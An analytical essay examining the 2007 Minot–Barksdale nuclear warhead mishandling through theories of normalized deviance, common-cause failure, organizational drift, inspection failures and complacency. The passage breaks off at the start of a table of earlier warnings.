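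The size of the paper signs was a flaw, but a worse one was that they marked the harmless missiles, so crews could recognize a live pylon only by the absence of a sign. This method works only if every inert pylon always has a sign. At Minot the number and position of the signs varied, and a missing sign might just have meant that someone had forgotten it.

Keeping live and inert missiles in the same shelter may not have been a lapse. Spencer and colleagues write that the Air Force prohibited this until at least 1992. But Raaberg found that Strategic Air Command had regularly mixed them when preparing for tests, training and ferry flights, and that its regulations allowed this if crews marked the difference. Raaberg's account seems more reliable because he refers to the regulations themselves.

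### Was this normalization of deviance?

Vaughan's account of the shuttle implies four conditions, and Minot meets some of them much better than others.

Before the departures began, there was clearly a standard for the breakout crew, which had to finish its check before anyone else started work. The standard for markings was much vaguer. An Air Force instruction required "readily visible" identification, but the Defense Science Board found no written directive explaining the phrase. A sheet of paper is arguably visible, so it's hard to say exactly when Minot stopped complying.

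The departures from procedure also recurred without visible harm. Towing during the check was established practice, and so was the spot check at Barksdale. The two bases had moved more than 200 missiles by then without an incident, so everyone who had looked through a window on a ferry pylon had presumably seen a dummy warhead. The investigators showed that partial and hurried checks were routine, but they had no count of how often crews skipped the payload check altogether.

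Normalization of deviance is weakest as an explanation of Minot where it requires people to have accepted the deviations openly and in good faith. The board concluded that the practices had evolved "without adequate review and approval above the wing level", and Minot had no equivalent of NASA's readiness reviews. Two of the changes, to the custody forms and to the load crew's checklist, do look like decisions someone made openly. The others seem to have spread by example.

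The testimony about what people believed is mixed. Some witnesses defended hooking up the trailer early, so long as the driver confirmed that the breakout crew had checked the missiles. That is a sincere local standard, which fits Vaughan's theory well, as does some crews' belief that "verify" didn't require looking. But the driver of 377 knowingly broke the rule, which Vaughan would consider an ordinary violation. Several others invoked their right not to incriminate themselves, so nobody knows what they believed.

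It's also hard to show that each accepted departure became the baseline for the next, as it did with the shuttle's nozzle joints. Staff at Minot may have cut back the markings step by step, from cones and placards to fewer placards and then to paper, but no one documented the steps. They could equally have made the change all at once, for example because they ran out of placards.

Normalization of deviance therefore explains fairly well how crews came to hitch up trailers during the check, but less well why apparently nobody did the check at all on August 29.

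### The Air Force's explanation

Raaberg attributed the transfer to "a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership". He called the handling team's failures the root cause, though he also said the problems began with the scheduling. He recommended disciplinary action against several people. When the Air Force presented his findings in the *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Major General Richard Newton described "an isolated incident" in which a few airmen at two bases had failed to follow sound procedures.

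There is good evidence for part of the leadership explanation. On June 25, 2007, two months before the flight, a two-person crew failed a surprise test on opening a shelter and checking missiles. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on August 29. Another sergeant on the handling team already had a reprimand for not following a checklist. The head of maintenance planning, who was about to retire, had told his superiors that his replacement wasn't up to the job, but they left the replacement in place. Better supervision could have dealt with all of these problems, whether or not leadership explains the scandals in general.

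But Newton's account doesn't explain much. Reporters asked him several times why the airmen hadn't followed the checklists, and he kept answering that they had lacked attention to detail, which only restates the failure. He also spoke of an "erosion" of standards at both bases. Senator John Warner pointed out in a statement for the Senate Armed Services Committee that an isolated incident and a long decline "seem at odds with each other".

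The board's evidence makes it hard to call the failure "isolated". Its members interviewed other breakout, convoy, load and flight crews, who had no part in the August flight, and found the same confusion about what the rules required. Raaberg's own recommendations also contradict the claim that the procedures were sound. He called the instructions on marking missiles vague, and he wanted the Air Force to rewrite them, bring back custody forms and add a payload check for load crews.

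The two explanations can both be true. Poor discipline describes what the handling team did that morning, and normalization describes how the standard supervisors should have enforced had become so loose. But they call for different remedies. Replacing a few airmen would fix the problem if they were its cause, but if crews at both bases had learned the same shortcuts, the replacements would learn them too.

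### Why four checks failed together

It seems very unlikely that four crews in a row would miss six nuclear warheads, but a shared weakness in their checks would make it much more likely.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each crew misses a live warhead 1 time in 100, and that one crew's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that all four miss it is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

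or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that 1 time in 1,000, all four crews share a belief that the load is inert, and that none of them looks because of it. The chance of joint failure becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.00000001),

which is almost exactly 1 in 1,000. That is about 100,000 times likelier than before, though the crews are just as careful as they were on every other occasion.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. Adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps. A fifth crew with the same error rate would cut the chance of every crew missing the warheads to 1 in 10 billion if their errors were independent, but would leave it at about 1 in 1,000 if a shared belief could mislead them all. In this illustration, given only that all four crews missed the warheads, a shared belief is about 100,000 times more likely to be the reason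 than four independent errors.

The crews at Minot had the same wrong information. The whiteboard, the slides and the wing's schedule all listed 203, and all came from one uncorrected set of slides. When the deputy head of the handling section tried to confirm the schedule, he was comparing copies of the same mistake. The crews also relied on each other. The team at the shelter accepted a colleague's word, the controller assumed the schedule was right, and the navigator treated the load as something Minot had already dealt with. Raaberg wrote of the munitions squadron that "they all assumed the other was doing their job".

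A shared belief can't be the whole explanation, because the crew that unloaded the bomber at Barksdale also expected dummy payloads and looked anyway. The belief led crews to skip a check only where they had already come to treat looking as optional, probably because of the earlier shortcuts.

Bad luck also played some part. Raaberg judged that Barksdale's maintenance staff would easily have caught the scheduling error, and that Minot's aircrews would have found the warheads before takeoff. The flight happened to combine Minot's scheduling with Barksdale's aircrew, the weaker half of each wing. If he is right, the navigator's failure had a partly separate cause, Barksdale's crew training, and the four checks were slightly less dependent on each other than in the illustration.

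Minot had three sources of information that didn't depend on the schedule. The head of the maintenance bay knew what had passed through her shop, but her colleagues overrode her. The database listed the warheads, and anyone could have noticed that the signs were missing, but nobody used either source. Among other things, Raaberg recommended testing every missile leaving the storage area with a radiation detector, which gives the same reading whatever its user expects to find. This would have been more useful than having another crew inspect the missiles by flashlight.

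### Perrow, high-reliability theory and Sagan

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, wrote in September 2007 that Gates should call in Charles Perrow or the political scientist Scott Sagan. In Arms Control Wonk's *Org Theory and the Barksdale Bombs* (2007), he warned that punishing people would not solve the problem if it lay in the organization. He guessed that new routines for retiring the missiles had caused the mistake, but Raaberg's audit later found that the ferry plan hadn't contributed. Perrow and Sagan were still the right theorists to suggest, since they had been arguing for years about whether this kind of safeguard can work.

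In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that events follow each other quickly and leave little chance to intervene. Where a system has both, small failures will eventually combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. He considered extra safety devices an unreliable cure because they add complexity.

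A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control to find out how some organizations do very dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. Their answer became known as high-reliability theory. Sagan summarized it as four conditions: leaders put safety first, the organization has backups for people and equipment, well-trained staff practice constantly and can make decisions on the spot, and the organization learns from its errors.

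Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation and the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan searched the records for near misses and found many.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. That same month, staff at Malmstrom rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service and improvised part of the launch system, bypassing some of the usual safeguards.

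In another of Sagan's cases, a safeguard created a hazard. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed nearby. Sagan argued that if it had hit the radar, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also thought that organizations learn less from near misses than the Berkeley group hoped, because people who fear blame tend to hide or play down their errors. La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man, since the group had never claimed that its conditions guaranteed safety. That objection seems fair. The near misses are also ambiguous as evidence, because something stopped the accident each time, in one case only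 an officer with a car.

Sagan took the point about backups further in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem", a 2004 article about guarding nuclear sites. He gave three reasons why adding backups can make a system less safe. The backups can introduce new common-cause failures. People may slack off because they expect someone else to do the work, which he called social shirking. And an organization that feels well protected may take bigger risks.

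Perrow's theory in its strict form doesn't fit Minot very well. The system was loosely coupled, since more than 23 hours passed between 203 leaving its shelter and takeoff, and anyone who checked the missiles with a flashlight in that time could have stopped the process. The failures were also foreseeable. The checks existed because a crew might pick up the wrong missiles and the next crew might not notice. Perrow had a separate category for accidents in which parts fail in a foreseeable sequence, and he would probably have put Minot there. The scheduling comes closer to his idea of complexity. It involved so many slides, meetings and versions that Raaberg called it "too complicated to describe".

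High-reliability theorists could say that Minot had kept the backups but lost the other conditions for reliability. Its crews practiced too little and its supervisors had stopped enforcing the rules. The theorists could cite the Barksdale unloading crew as an example of the system working when people keep up the habit of checking. But this explanation is available after any accident. The bomber force had gone nearly 40 years without such a flight and might have counted as highly reliable until August 29, so the theory needs a way to identify lapsed conditions before an accident.

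Sagan's argument about shirking fits the testimony most closely. People at each stage took someone else's word for the payload because there were other checks before and after theirs. But more checks don't always seem to mean less care. ICBM warheads had the extra safeguard of signed custody forms, yet the Defense Science Board was much happier with how the missile wings were doing.

One possible answer is that signing for a serial number, unlike adding another checker, makes one named person responsible for one particular weapon. That leaves less room to assume that somebody else has looked. A signature alone isn't enough, since Minot's crew chief signed for the missiles too. The missile wings also moved warheads off base often, so practice could explain the difference from Minot just as well.

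The Air Force's first reaction also fits what Sagan wrote about blame, because it blamed a small group of careless airmen and defended the procedures. Its next step was closer to the learning that the Berkeley group had in mind. By June 2008 it had banned the storage of nuclear and conventional weapons in the same structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). The Defense Science Board had asked for a wider separation that would also cover missiles with dummy payloads. With separate shelters, a crew sent to collect dummies would have no reason to open a shelter that held warheads, even if the crew was no more careful than before.

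## How practice drifted from the rules between 1991 and 2007

Normalization of deviance requires people to openly accept a departure from their own standard, and few people at Minot seem to have done so. Theories of drift, which don't require this acceptance, attribute the loss of safeguards to many small adjustments, each sensible to the person making it, whose combined effect nobody assesses.

The best-known theories of drift come from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, the organizational researcher Scott Snook and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. Their theories overlap a good deal but differ on what causes drift and when it becomes dangerous.

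### Rasmussen's boundaries

Rasmussen worked on industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) starts from the observation that practically nobody follows rules to the letter. The person who writes an instruction can't foresee what else the worker will have to do at the same time. Obeying every rule can therefore disrupt work so much that civil servants use it as a form of strike.

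He draws the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three edges. The organization fails economically beyond the first, and the workload exceeds what people will tolerate beyond the second. The third is the limit of safe work, and anyone who crosses it may be unable to get back.

Inside the area, people constantly try slightly different ways of working, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But the work drifts toward the limit of safety, because managers push for efficiency, away from the economic edge, and workers look for easier methods, away from the workload edge. Safety campaigns counter this drift only while someone keeps them going.

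Layers of safeguards make the problem harder to see. A worker who skips one check notices no effect, because the other checks still hold. How close he is to an accident depends on what people in other departments have skipped, and he can't see that. Rasmussen concluded that layered defenses are likely to decay wherever the pressure to save money dominates.

His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had decided the ship's design, docks, loads, schedule and crew routines, each trying to save money in one part of the business. Rasmussen thought that preventing the slip that triggers such an accident does little good, since another slip would probably trigger it later.

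### Snook's stages and Dekker's small steps

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, while an Air Force radar plane was controlling both flights. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook, an Army officer, explained the shootdown as a result of practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

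His model tracks how closely groups depend on each other, and whether people go by the written rules or by the task in front of them. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, sets out the stages:

1. **Designed.** Planners assume that every group depends closely on the others, and write strict rules.
2. **Engineered.** Work begins. The groups turn out to depend on each other less than the planners assumed, but people still follow the rules.
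3. **Applied.** With experience, people adapt the rules to the task. Each group assumes that the others still follow the original ones.
4. **Failed.** A rare event suddenly makes the groups depend on each other, and their local habits don't fit together.
5. **Redesigned.** Managers tighten the rules, often too much, and the cycle starts again.

Rasmussen thought that each step of drift brings the work closer to an accident. In Snook's account, a local habit can be harmless for years and then become dangerous when another group relies on its colleagues following the written rules. He also thought that stricter rules leave room for more drift.

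Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes how organizations short of money or time move toward disaster in small steps, each of which looks reasonable next to the one before. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes these steps as "locally rational" choices that accumulate in a complex system. Dekker adds that regulators, inspectors and safety offices take part in the drift. They depend on the organization for information and tend to judge each change against the last one they approved.

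One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 after a badly lubricated part in its tail wore out. The interval between lubrications had grown over the decades from about 300 to about 2,550 flight hours, and the regulator had accepted the extensions.

Rasmussen would ask what effort was saved by skipping a check. Snook would ask who else was relying on that check, and Dekker would look for the inspector who had let the omission pass.

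Rasmussen's account fits the flight line at Minot well, since nearly every shortcut saved time and the other checks hid its effect. Snook's account fits in part. After the bombers came off alert in 1991, crews took weapons out mainly for exercises and put them back afterward, so a missed check rarely affected anyone else. The ferry flights made two bases depend on each other's checks, and the navigator from Barksdale assumed that Minot had done its part. But this change was hardly as sudden as the one Snook describes, because the flights were routine by August 2007 and the crews had plenty of time to catch the mistake.

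### The loss of attention above the wing

The crews' shortcuts lasted because nobody above the wing reviewed them. The Defense Science Board attributes this to a long decline in attention to nuclear weapons, which it traces to eight changes: the end of the Cold War, the shrinking of the nuclear forces, the dissolution of Strategic Air Command, the scattering of nuclear responsibilities among many offices, the addition of other missions, repeated drives to cut headquarters staff, the lack of major new nuclear programs, and the demands of other military operations. The board writes that most of these changes had good reasons and some were clearly positive, and it objects only to their combined effect.

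To measure the effect, the board compared the most senior people whose main daily work was nuclear weapons in 1990 and in 2007.

| Organization | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Senate-confirmed assistant for atomic energy, with direct access to the secretary on safety and security | Deputy to an assistant with several missions, who reports to an under secretary |
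| Pentagon policy office | Deputy assistant secretary | Mid-level civilian director |
| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Staff | Two-star general | Colonel |
| Navy Staff | One-star admiral | Mid-level civilian |
| Combatant command | Four-star general | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Major air command | Four-star general | Colonel |
| Bomber air forces | Two three-star generals | One three-star general with several missions |

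The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall, because the two four-star generals of 1990 were the same man, who held both commands. Rank decides who can win an argument about staff or money, though it is a poor measure of attention, since a colonel who works on nothing else may know the subject better than a busy general. *Organizational and Cultural Erosion of the ICBM Nuclear Enterprise* (Stout, 2010), a paper by a missile officer at the Air War College, reports that when the Air Staff dissolved its nuclear directorate in 2006, several colonels each got a piece of the work and no general was left to speak for it.

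The Eighth Air Force, the headquarters between the bomber wings and Air Combat Command, is probably the clearest case of drift above the wing level. The Air Force knew in 1992 that a command full of fighter units might neglect the bombers. The same concern had earlier led it to move its transport planes and special operations forces out of such a command. It therefore put the bombers under the Eighth, which had been a strategic bomber headquarters since early in World War II.

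Over the following years the Air Force gave the Eighth other missions and cut its staff. To cut more posts, it moved responsibility for the B-52s' training, operations and maintenance up to Air Combat Command. By 2007 the Eighth had no daily responsibility for the B-52s, and staffing decisions had removed a safeguard that the Air Force had set up for a stated reason.

US Strategic Command, the joint headquarters that would direct the nuclear forces in a war, had meanwhile taken on seven other missions, including space, missile defense and computer networks. Its nuclear work was spread across 24 offices. The most senior person working on it full time was an officer one rank below colonel, filling a colonel's post. In the command's Air Force component, 13 of 31 posts were vacant.

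Strategic Command had no B-52s under its control, though some people assumed it was overseeing the nuclear bombers day to day. The headquarters had the same problem as the crews at Minot, where everyone assumed that someone else had checked.

The work had shrunk less than the arsenal. The board counted 20 types of nuclear aircraft, missiles and warheads in the Air Force in 1990 and 13 in 2007, and each type needed people who understood it.

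B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically told the board that they spent between 5 and 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. The course for new B-52 crews at Barksdale had one nuclear simulator session, and neither that course nor the advanced weapons course included a nuclear training flight. The instructor crews weren't qualified for nuclear missions. A new crew could spend 120 days in Guam on conventional duty before it qualified for the nuclear role.

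One B-52 commander told the board, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." Most of the people handling bomber weapons had never served on nuclear alert and had come to see taking the weapons out as an exercise. That view probably matters more than the hours, because someone who expects to put the missile back in the shelter that evening has less reason to look inside it.

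Only some of these changes look like drift. Ending daily alert and breaking up Strategic Air Command were large decisions that leaders made in public, within about nine months of each other. The staff cuts, vacant posts and extra missions look more like the small steps of drift, and the board found little sign that anyone had considered their combined effect. It seems reasonable to say that the leadership chose to give nuclear weapons a lower priority in 1991 and 1992, and that headquarters then drifted much further than it had chosen to go.

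The board is less convincing about how this affected work on the flight line. Its findings show that no headquarters above the wing concentrated on the nuclear mission. But inspectors were responsible for checking how crews at Minot hitched up a trailer, and the board doesn't show that a general with more time for nuclear weapons would have learned about it.

### Why units kept passing their inspections

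Inspections are a good test of Dekker's claim about protective bodies, because inspectors visited the bomber wings throughout these years. Besides surety inspections, the wings had readiness inspections, which tested whether they could carry out their nuclear mission in time.

Readiness inspections declined sharply, according to the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008). Before 1992, each bomber wing had one every 18 months. The wing had to get its whole force ready within a time limit, then launch, refuel, navigate to a target and make a simulated attack, which the inspectors scored. No inspections took place between 1992 and 1996. They resumed after an advisory panel pointed out the gap to the head of Air Combat Command, but only every 36 months. A wing then normally had to prepare one squadron, and sometimes only one aircraft.

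The Air & Space Forces Association's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* quotes Welch telling senators in February 2008 that "the scope got more and more limited". This is true of the readiness inspections, but the surety inspections had grown. They still took place every 18 months, and inspectors had added loading exercises and tests of emergency procedures to make up for the missing readiness inspections. Crews did the added tasks without a time limit, so inspectors didn't see how crews performed under pressure. The board thought the additions also distracted inspectors from the technical checks that surety inspections were for.

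Surety inspections regularly covered taking weapons out of storage, moving them to the aircraft, loading them, and handing them over to the aircrew, which were the stages at which crews failed at Minot in August 2007. Yet the Defense Science Board found no surety report that had identified the crews' shortcuts or questioned why signed custody forms were no longer used. A narrow scope therefore can't explain why inspectors missed the shortcuts.

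After the flight, between September 2007 and April 2008, Air Force teams held 21 surety inspections and gave a pass in 20 of them. By then every inspector knew what had gone wrong. The board said that so many passes would have seemed "somewhat incredible" even when attention to nuclear weapons was at its height. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a separate Pentagon body, took part in the same inspections and judged five of the units unsatisfactory.

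When the agency's inspectors disagreed with the Air Force's, the Air Force's report determined the rating, and the Pentagon's senior leaders didn't review the agency's reports. Stout cites another Defense Science Board report from 2008, which found that Strategic Command had not observed a nuclear inspection in five years.

The board also found that the Air Force required no formal qualification for its inspectors and had no training course for them. The inspection teams were supposed to meet every six months to compare their standards but had met once in two years. Some inspectors also had to educate and mentor the units they were judging, which the board thought could lead to "inappropriate empathy".

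The rules had also become vaguer. In the early 1990s the Air Force replaced its regulations with "instructions", which people in the force understood were meant to specify what to do but not how. Inspectors and supervisors then argued about what the instructions meant. It would have been hard to fail a crew for not looking inside a missile if the checklist only required the crew to "verify" the payload.

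Advance notice of inspections may have been another reason, since a crew that knows an inspector is coming can follow every rule for a day. Stout recalls that Strategic Air Command used to inspect its missile units without notice. In February 2008 the Air Force told the Senate that it was considering giving less notice before surety inspections, though it still had confidence in the inspections. A handling crew at Minot failed a surprise test in June 2007, which suggests that advance notice made a difference.

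On the whole, this evidence supports Dekker. The inspectors helped the shortcuts last by certifying the units that used them, with no apparent plan to deceive. It is harder to show that the inspectors themselves had drifted, because the board gives no pass rates from before 1992. Strategic Air Command's inspectors may have been tougher or may only have had that reputation.

The Navy's record suggests that inspectors don't inevitably drift from the rules. Navy teams inspected 20 submarine crews every 15 months, and each finding had to refer to a specific instruction or manual. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's inspectors divided the work with the Navy's and put their findings in the same report, so nobody could simply ignore them. The board saw no need for major changes, but it had looked at the Navy less closely because nobody had complained.

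### Objections to drift as an explanation

Drift is easy to see after an accident. Anyone who knows about the warheads at Barksdale can look back through fifteen years of reorganizations and pick out the ones that seem to have led to the incident. When the staff cuts of the 1990s were made, they were among hundreds of decisions, most of which had no serious consequences.

Some of this drift could have been foreseen or challenged at the time. In 1995 a Pentagon advisory panel predicted that as people with alert experience moved on, headquarters' lack of attention would show in the attitudes of bomber commanders and crews. The panel gave no date, but it identified the right force and a plausible mechanism twelve years before the 2007 incident. Some of the changes also broke an established principle. The nuclear enterprise had long rejected arrangements in which a single failure could defeat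 the whole safeguard, and the board judged that dropping the custody checks had created that possibility. An officer could have objected on those grounds as soon as the forms were dropped.

The first reply raises a problem, however. If the panel could see the decline in 1995, drift was not invisible, and theories of drift don't explain much about why the people who heard the warning did so little.

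Another objection is that almost any history can be told as drift. Every organization changes its habits over fifteen years, and a writer can describe nearly any change as a small, locally reasonable step. Looser practice counts as drift, and stricter practice fits the redesign stage of Snook's model, so the theory can't explain why one occurred instead of the other.

This is a serious problem for the loose use of "drift". Rasmussen's version is easier to test because he specifies a direction and a cause. Practice should move toward less cost and effort, and it should move fastest where nothing opposes the change. But the investigators described the pressures only in general terms. Nobody measured how much time the crews saved, or whether they took more shortcuts when they were busier.

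The theories also rest on cases chosen because they ended badly. Rasmussen cites the disasters at Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, Snook studied a shootdown, and Dekker writes about crashes. If 90 percent of organizations drifted and drift had no effect on accidents, investigators would still find drift before about 90 percent of accidents. To learn whether drift does harm, researchers need to know how common it is in organizations that stay safe.

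The submarine force kept its nuclear mission, its inspections, and an admiral-led technical office that had changed little since 1957, and it had no part in the scandals. But the Navy Staff in Washington lost its senior nuclear posts much as the Air Staff did. This suggests that losing senior posts at headquarters did limited damage where the organization closer to the weapons stayed intact. The three nuclear forces are too few to prove this, and they differ in many other ways.

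The ICBM force is a less reliable comparison because sources disagree about it. The Defense Science Board judged that the force had stayed tightly focused on its mission, whereas Stout argues that its culture had been eroding since Space Command took over in 1993. She describes officers without missile experience commanding missile units, in one case at three consecutive levels of command. She relies mostly on her own and her colleagues' experience, and she wrote after the Air Force had accepted that its nuclear culture had declined.

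The board also had less evidence about the missile force than about the bombers. It listed interviews with crews at both bomber bases, but for the missile force it listed only meetings with commanders and departments, and it didn't list Malmstrom. The board may well still have been right about the missile crews' focus in 2007.

The hardest objection to answer is that useful adaptation looks the same as drift while it is happening. Rasmussen himself thought many violations of formal rules were quite rational. Roblog's *Drifting into failure* (2022) points out that an organization open to new ideas can drift into success. Krasnovsky's *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (2026) warns of the same problem in software operations, where monitoring can fail to distinguish safe trade-offs from mounting risk.

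In Stout's example from the missile force, Space Command's officers asked whether crews could "do our mission more smartly" and tried new kinds of testing, different lengths of crew tour and a three-day alert. She writes that each experiment failed and weakened the force's discipline. Had the three-day alert worked, it would have been seen as a sensible reform rather than as drift.

Rasmussen proposes making the limits of safe work visible, so that people can adapt freely inside them, instead of policing every departure from the rules. For the weapon crews, this would mean asking whether a shortcut removes a check that nothing else replaces. Hitching up a trailer during the inspection is fairly harmless if the driver can't leave until someone has looked into every missile, but dangerous if the trailer leaves before then. Crews could have asked this question as easily in 2000 as in 2007, without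 knowing how things would turn out.

### What would count against drift

Drift can explain the Minot flight only if practice had changed since the days of Strategic Air Command. If crews then had also hitched up trailers early and glanced at only one missile in six, the Air Force had been careless all along and was simply lucky until 2007. Raaberg's discovery that the old command had regularly stored live and inert missiles together is a small piece of evidence that practice had not changed. But advisory panels still rated the operating units highly in 1995 and 1998. Headquarters had already lost much of its focus by then, so the decline seems to have begun there and reached the crews later, as experienced people left.

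Signed orders would also count against drift as an explanation. If a commander had reviewed the risk of dropping custody forms for bomber weapons and approved it in writing, dropping them would be an ordinary bad decision. If documents from 1992 showed that leaders above the wing had expected the bomber force's nuclear skills to decline and accepted it, their whole part in the events would be an ordinary bad decision too.

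Rasmussen's version would be less plausible if the shortcuts had saved no effort, or if crews under little pressure had taken just as many. Snook's would be less plausible if the crews had known all along that other crews were skipping their checks, since his model depends on each group trusting the others to follow the rules. A few witnesses at Minot came close to admitting that their own team skipped checks, but not that other teams did.

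The board's table gives figures only for 1990 and 2007, so it can't show whether the decline was gradual or happened all at once in 1992. Old copies of the crews' checklists, with revision dates, and surety inspection reports from the 1990s would help settle the question.

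## Complacency and the warnings that went unheeded

Complacency means being less vigilant than a hazard warrants, usually after a long time without accidents. It depends on what people believe about the danger, whereas drift can happen without anyone changing their mind about it. Investigators and journalists often use the word "complacency", but they use it for several different things.

### Three meanings of complacency

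In everyday use, complacency means one person's lapse. The clearest case at Minot is the driver who towed the correctly prepared pylon. He knew he should check his load but didn't, because he was sure it was harmless.

An organization can also become complacent by trusting its own good record. In a 1988 article on Challenger, William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described how each success makes managers more confident about the next attempt. Safety margins start to look like waste, and people trim them until something breaks. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that a working safeguard produces no event, so people notice its cost but not what it prevents. Organizations therefore tend to strengthen their safeguards after an accident and let them weaken as years pass without another.

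Reason called the weaknesses that build up in this way "latent conditions" because they do no harm until they combine with an error. The paper signs at Minot, for example, were adequate as long as crews brought out the right pylons.

The third meaning comes from experiments on automation. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 40 people fly a simulator by hand while an automatic system monitored for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing faults it missed. But people who had nothing to do except watch for faults did well with either system. This suggests that people over-rely on a machine partly to cope with a busy job.

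Minot's crews relied on each other in a similar way, rather than on a machine. Nobody has shown that the experimental results also apply to reliance on colleagues.

Complacency is easily confused with the other two theories. A group that normalizes deviance changes its standard, while a complacent person keeps the old standard and assumes the work still meets it. Drift doesn't require either belief. The navigator from Barksdale shows how the three can combine. His squadron's habit of spot checks was drift, and he believed he had been trained to do them, which is at least close to normalization. After looking into one missile, he was confident that the other eleven were also dummies, which was complacency. Without that confidence, the habit would probably have bothered him.

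### What a clean record proves

A thousand safe movements are some evidence that movements are safe, so trusting a good record isn't irrational. The strength of that evidence can be calculated.

Suppose that each movement goes wrong with probability *p*, and that one movement has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* movements in a row without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent. For 1,000 movements,

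(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003.

The true rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is close to 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large.

Minot's record was much shorter. Its crews had shipped more than 200 missiles before August 2007, and a bomber carries twelve, so there had been about 17 flights. Counting missiles instead of flights would overstate the evidence, because crews prepare and load them six at a time. With 17 flights and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 16 percent, so the record was compatible with a process that would put live warheads on about one flight in six.

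Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes a constant rate. If crews were checking less carefully each year, the early flights were evidence about a more careful process than the one used later.

A clean record is even weaker evidence about rarer disasters, such as a crash that scatters plutonium. If one process causes such a disaster once in 10,000 movements and another once in 10 million, the first has a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 movements without a disaster, and the second has a 99.99 percent chance. Observing 1,000 clean movements therefore does almost nothing to distinguish the two processes. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million would require about 3 million clean movements.

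Smaller failures are more informative because they are more common. If crews skip one payload check in ten, an observer who watches 50 checks will see about five skipped.

The Air Force collected reports of small failures, code-named "Dull Sword", but kept them badly. Hans Kristensen, in *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear*, reports that Air Combat Command gave him a list of 237 such reports since 2001. Until the command set up a database in 2005, the Air Force deleted each record once the problem was fixed, or after two years. Kristensen had also asked for "Bent Spears", the more serious category that news reports used for the Minot flight, but the list contained none. An officer told him off the record that they hadn't known what to call the flight.

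### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner tried to explain why organizations fail to learn from such signs. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he read 84 official British accident reports and found that the disasters had usually been developing for years. He divided this development into six stages:

1. People share beliefs about the hazards they face, and have rules that match those beliefs.
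2. Events that contradict the beliefs pile up, and nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Turner called this the incubation period.
3. Something happens that people can't ignore or explain away.
4. The disaster itself follows.
5. People rescue what they can, with a first rough idea of what went wrong.
6. Inquiries establish what happened, and people change their beliefs and rules.

One of his main cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The coal industry thought of danger as something found underground and had no proper rules for waste heaps. Local people had complained, but the Coal Board's officials thought they knew better.

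Turner also described "decoys", problems that draw attention away from the one that matters. At Aberfan, people had worried mainly about the wet slurry on the heap, and dealing with the slurry made the danger seem resolved.

Turner's theory differs from complacency because the people it describes may be worried and working hard. They fail because each of them has only some of the facts, or because they are focused on a different hazard.

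### The warnings before 2007

The US nuclear force is a good test of this theory because many people warned about its decline. In its study of the Minot flight, the Defense Science Board quotes three earlier reports and describes them as a small part of a much larger set. The oldest is by the board's predecessor, the Joint Advisory Committee on Nuclear Weapons Surety. The board dates it to 1995, although one excerpt mentions an event of March 1996. The other two are the Defense Science Board (1998) study of nuclear deterrence and the Defense Science Board (2006) study of nuclear capabilities, which appeared eight months before the flight.

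The board doesn't quote every warning. Pavel Podvig (2007), a researcher on nuclear forces, describes an internal Air Force document from 1998 that Kristensen had obtained. Neary, Preisinger and colleagues (2001), in *A Baseline Assessment of DOD Staff Nuclear Expertise*, interviewed more than 90 people for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

| Warning | Recipient | Main concern | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
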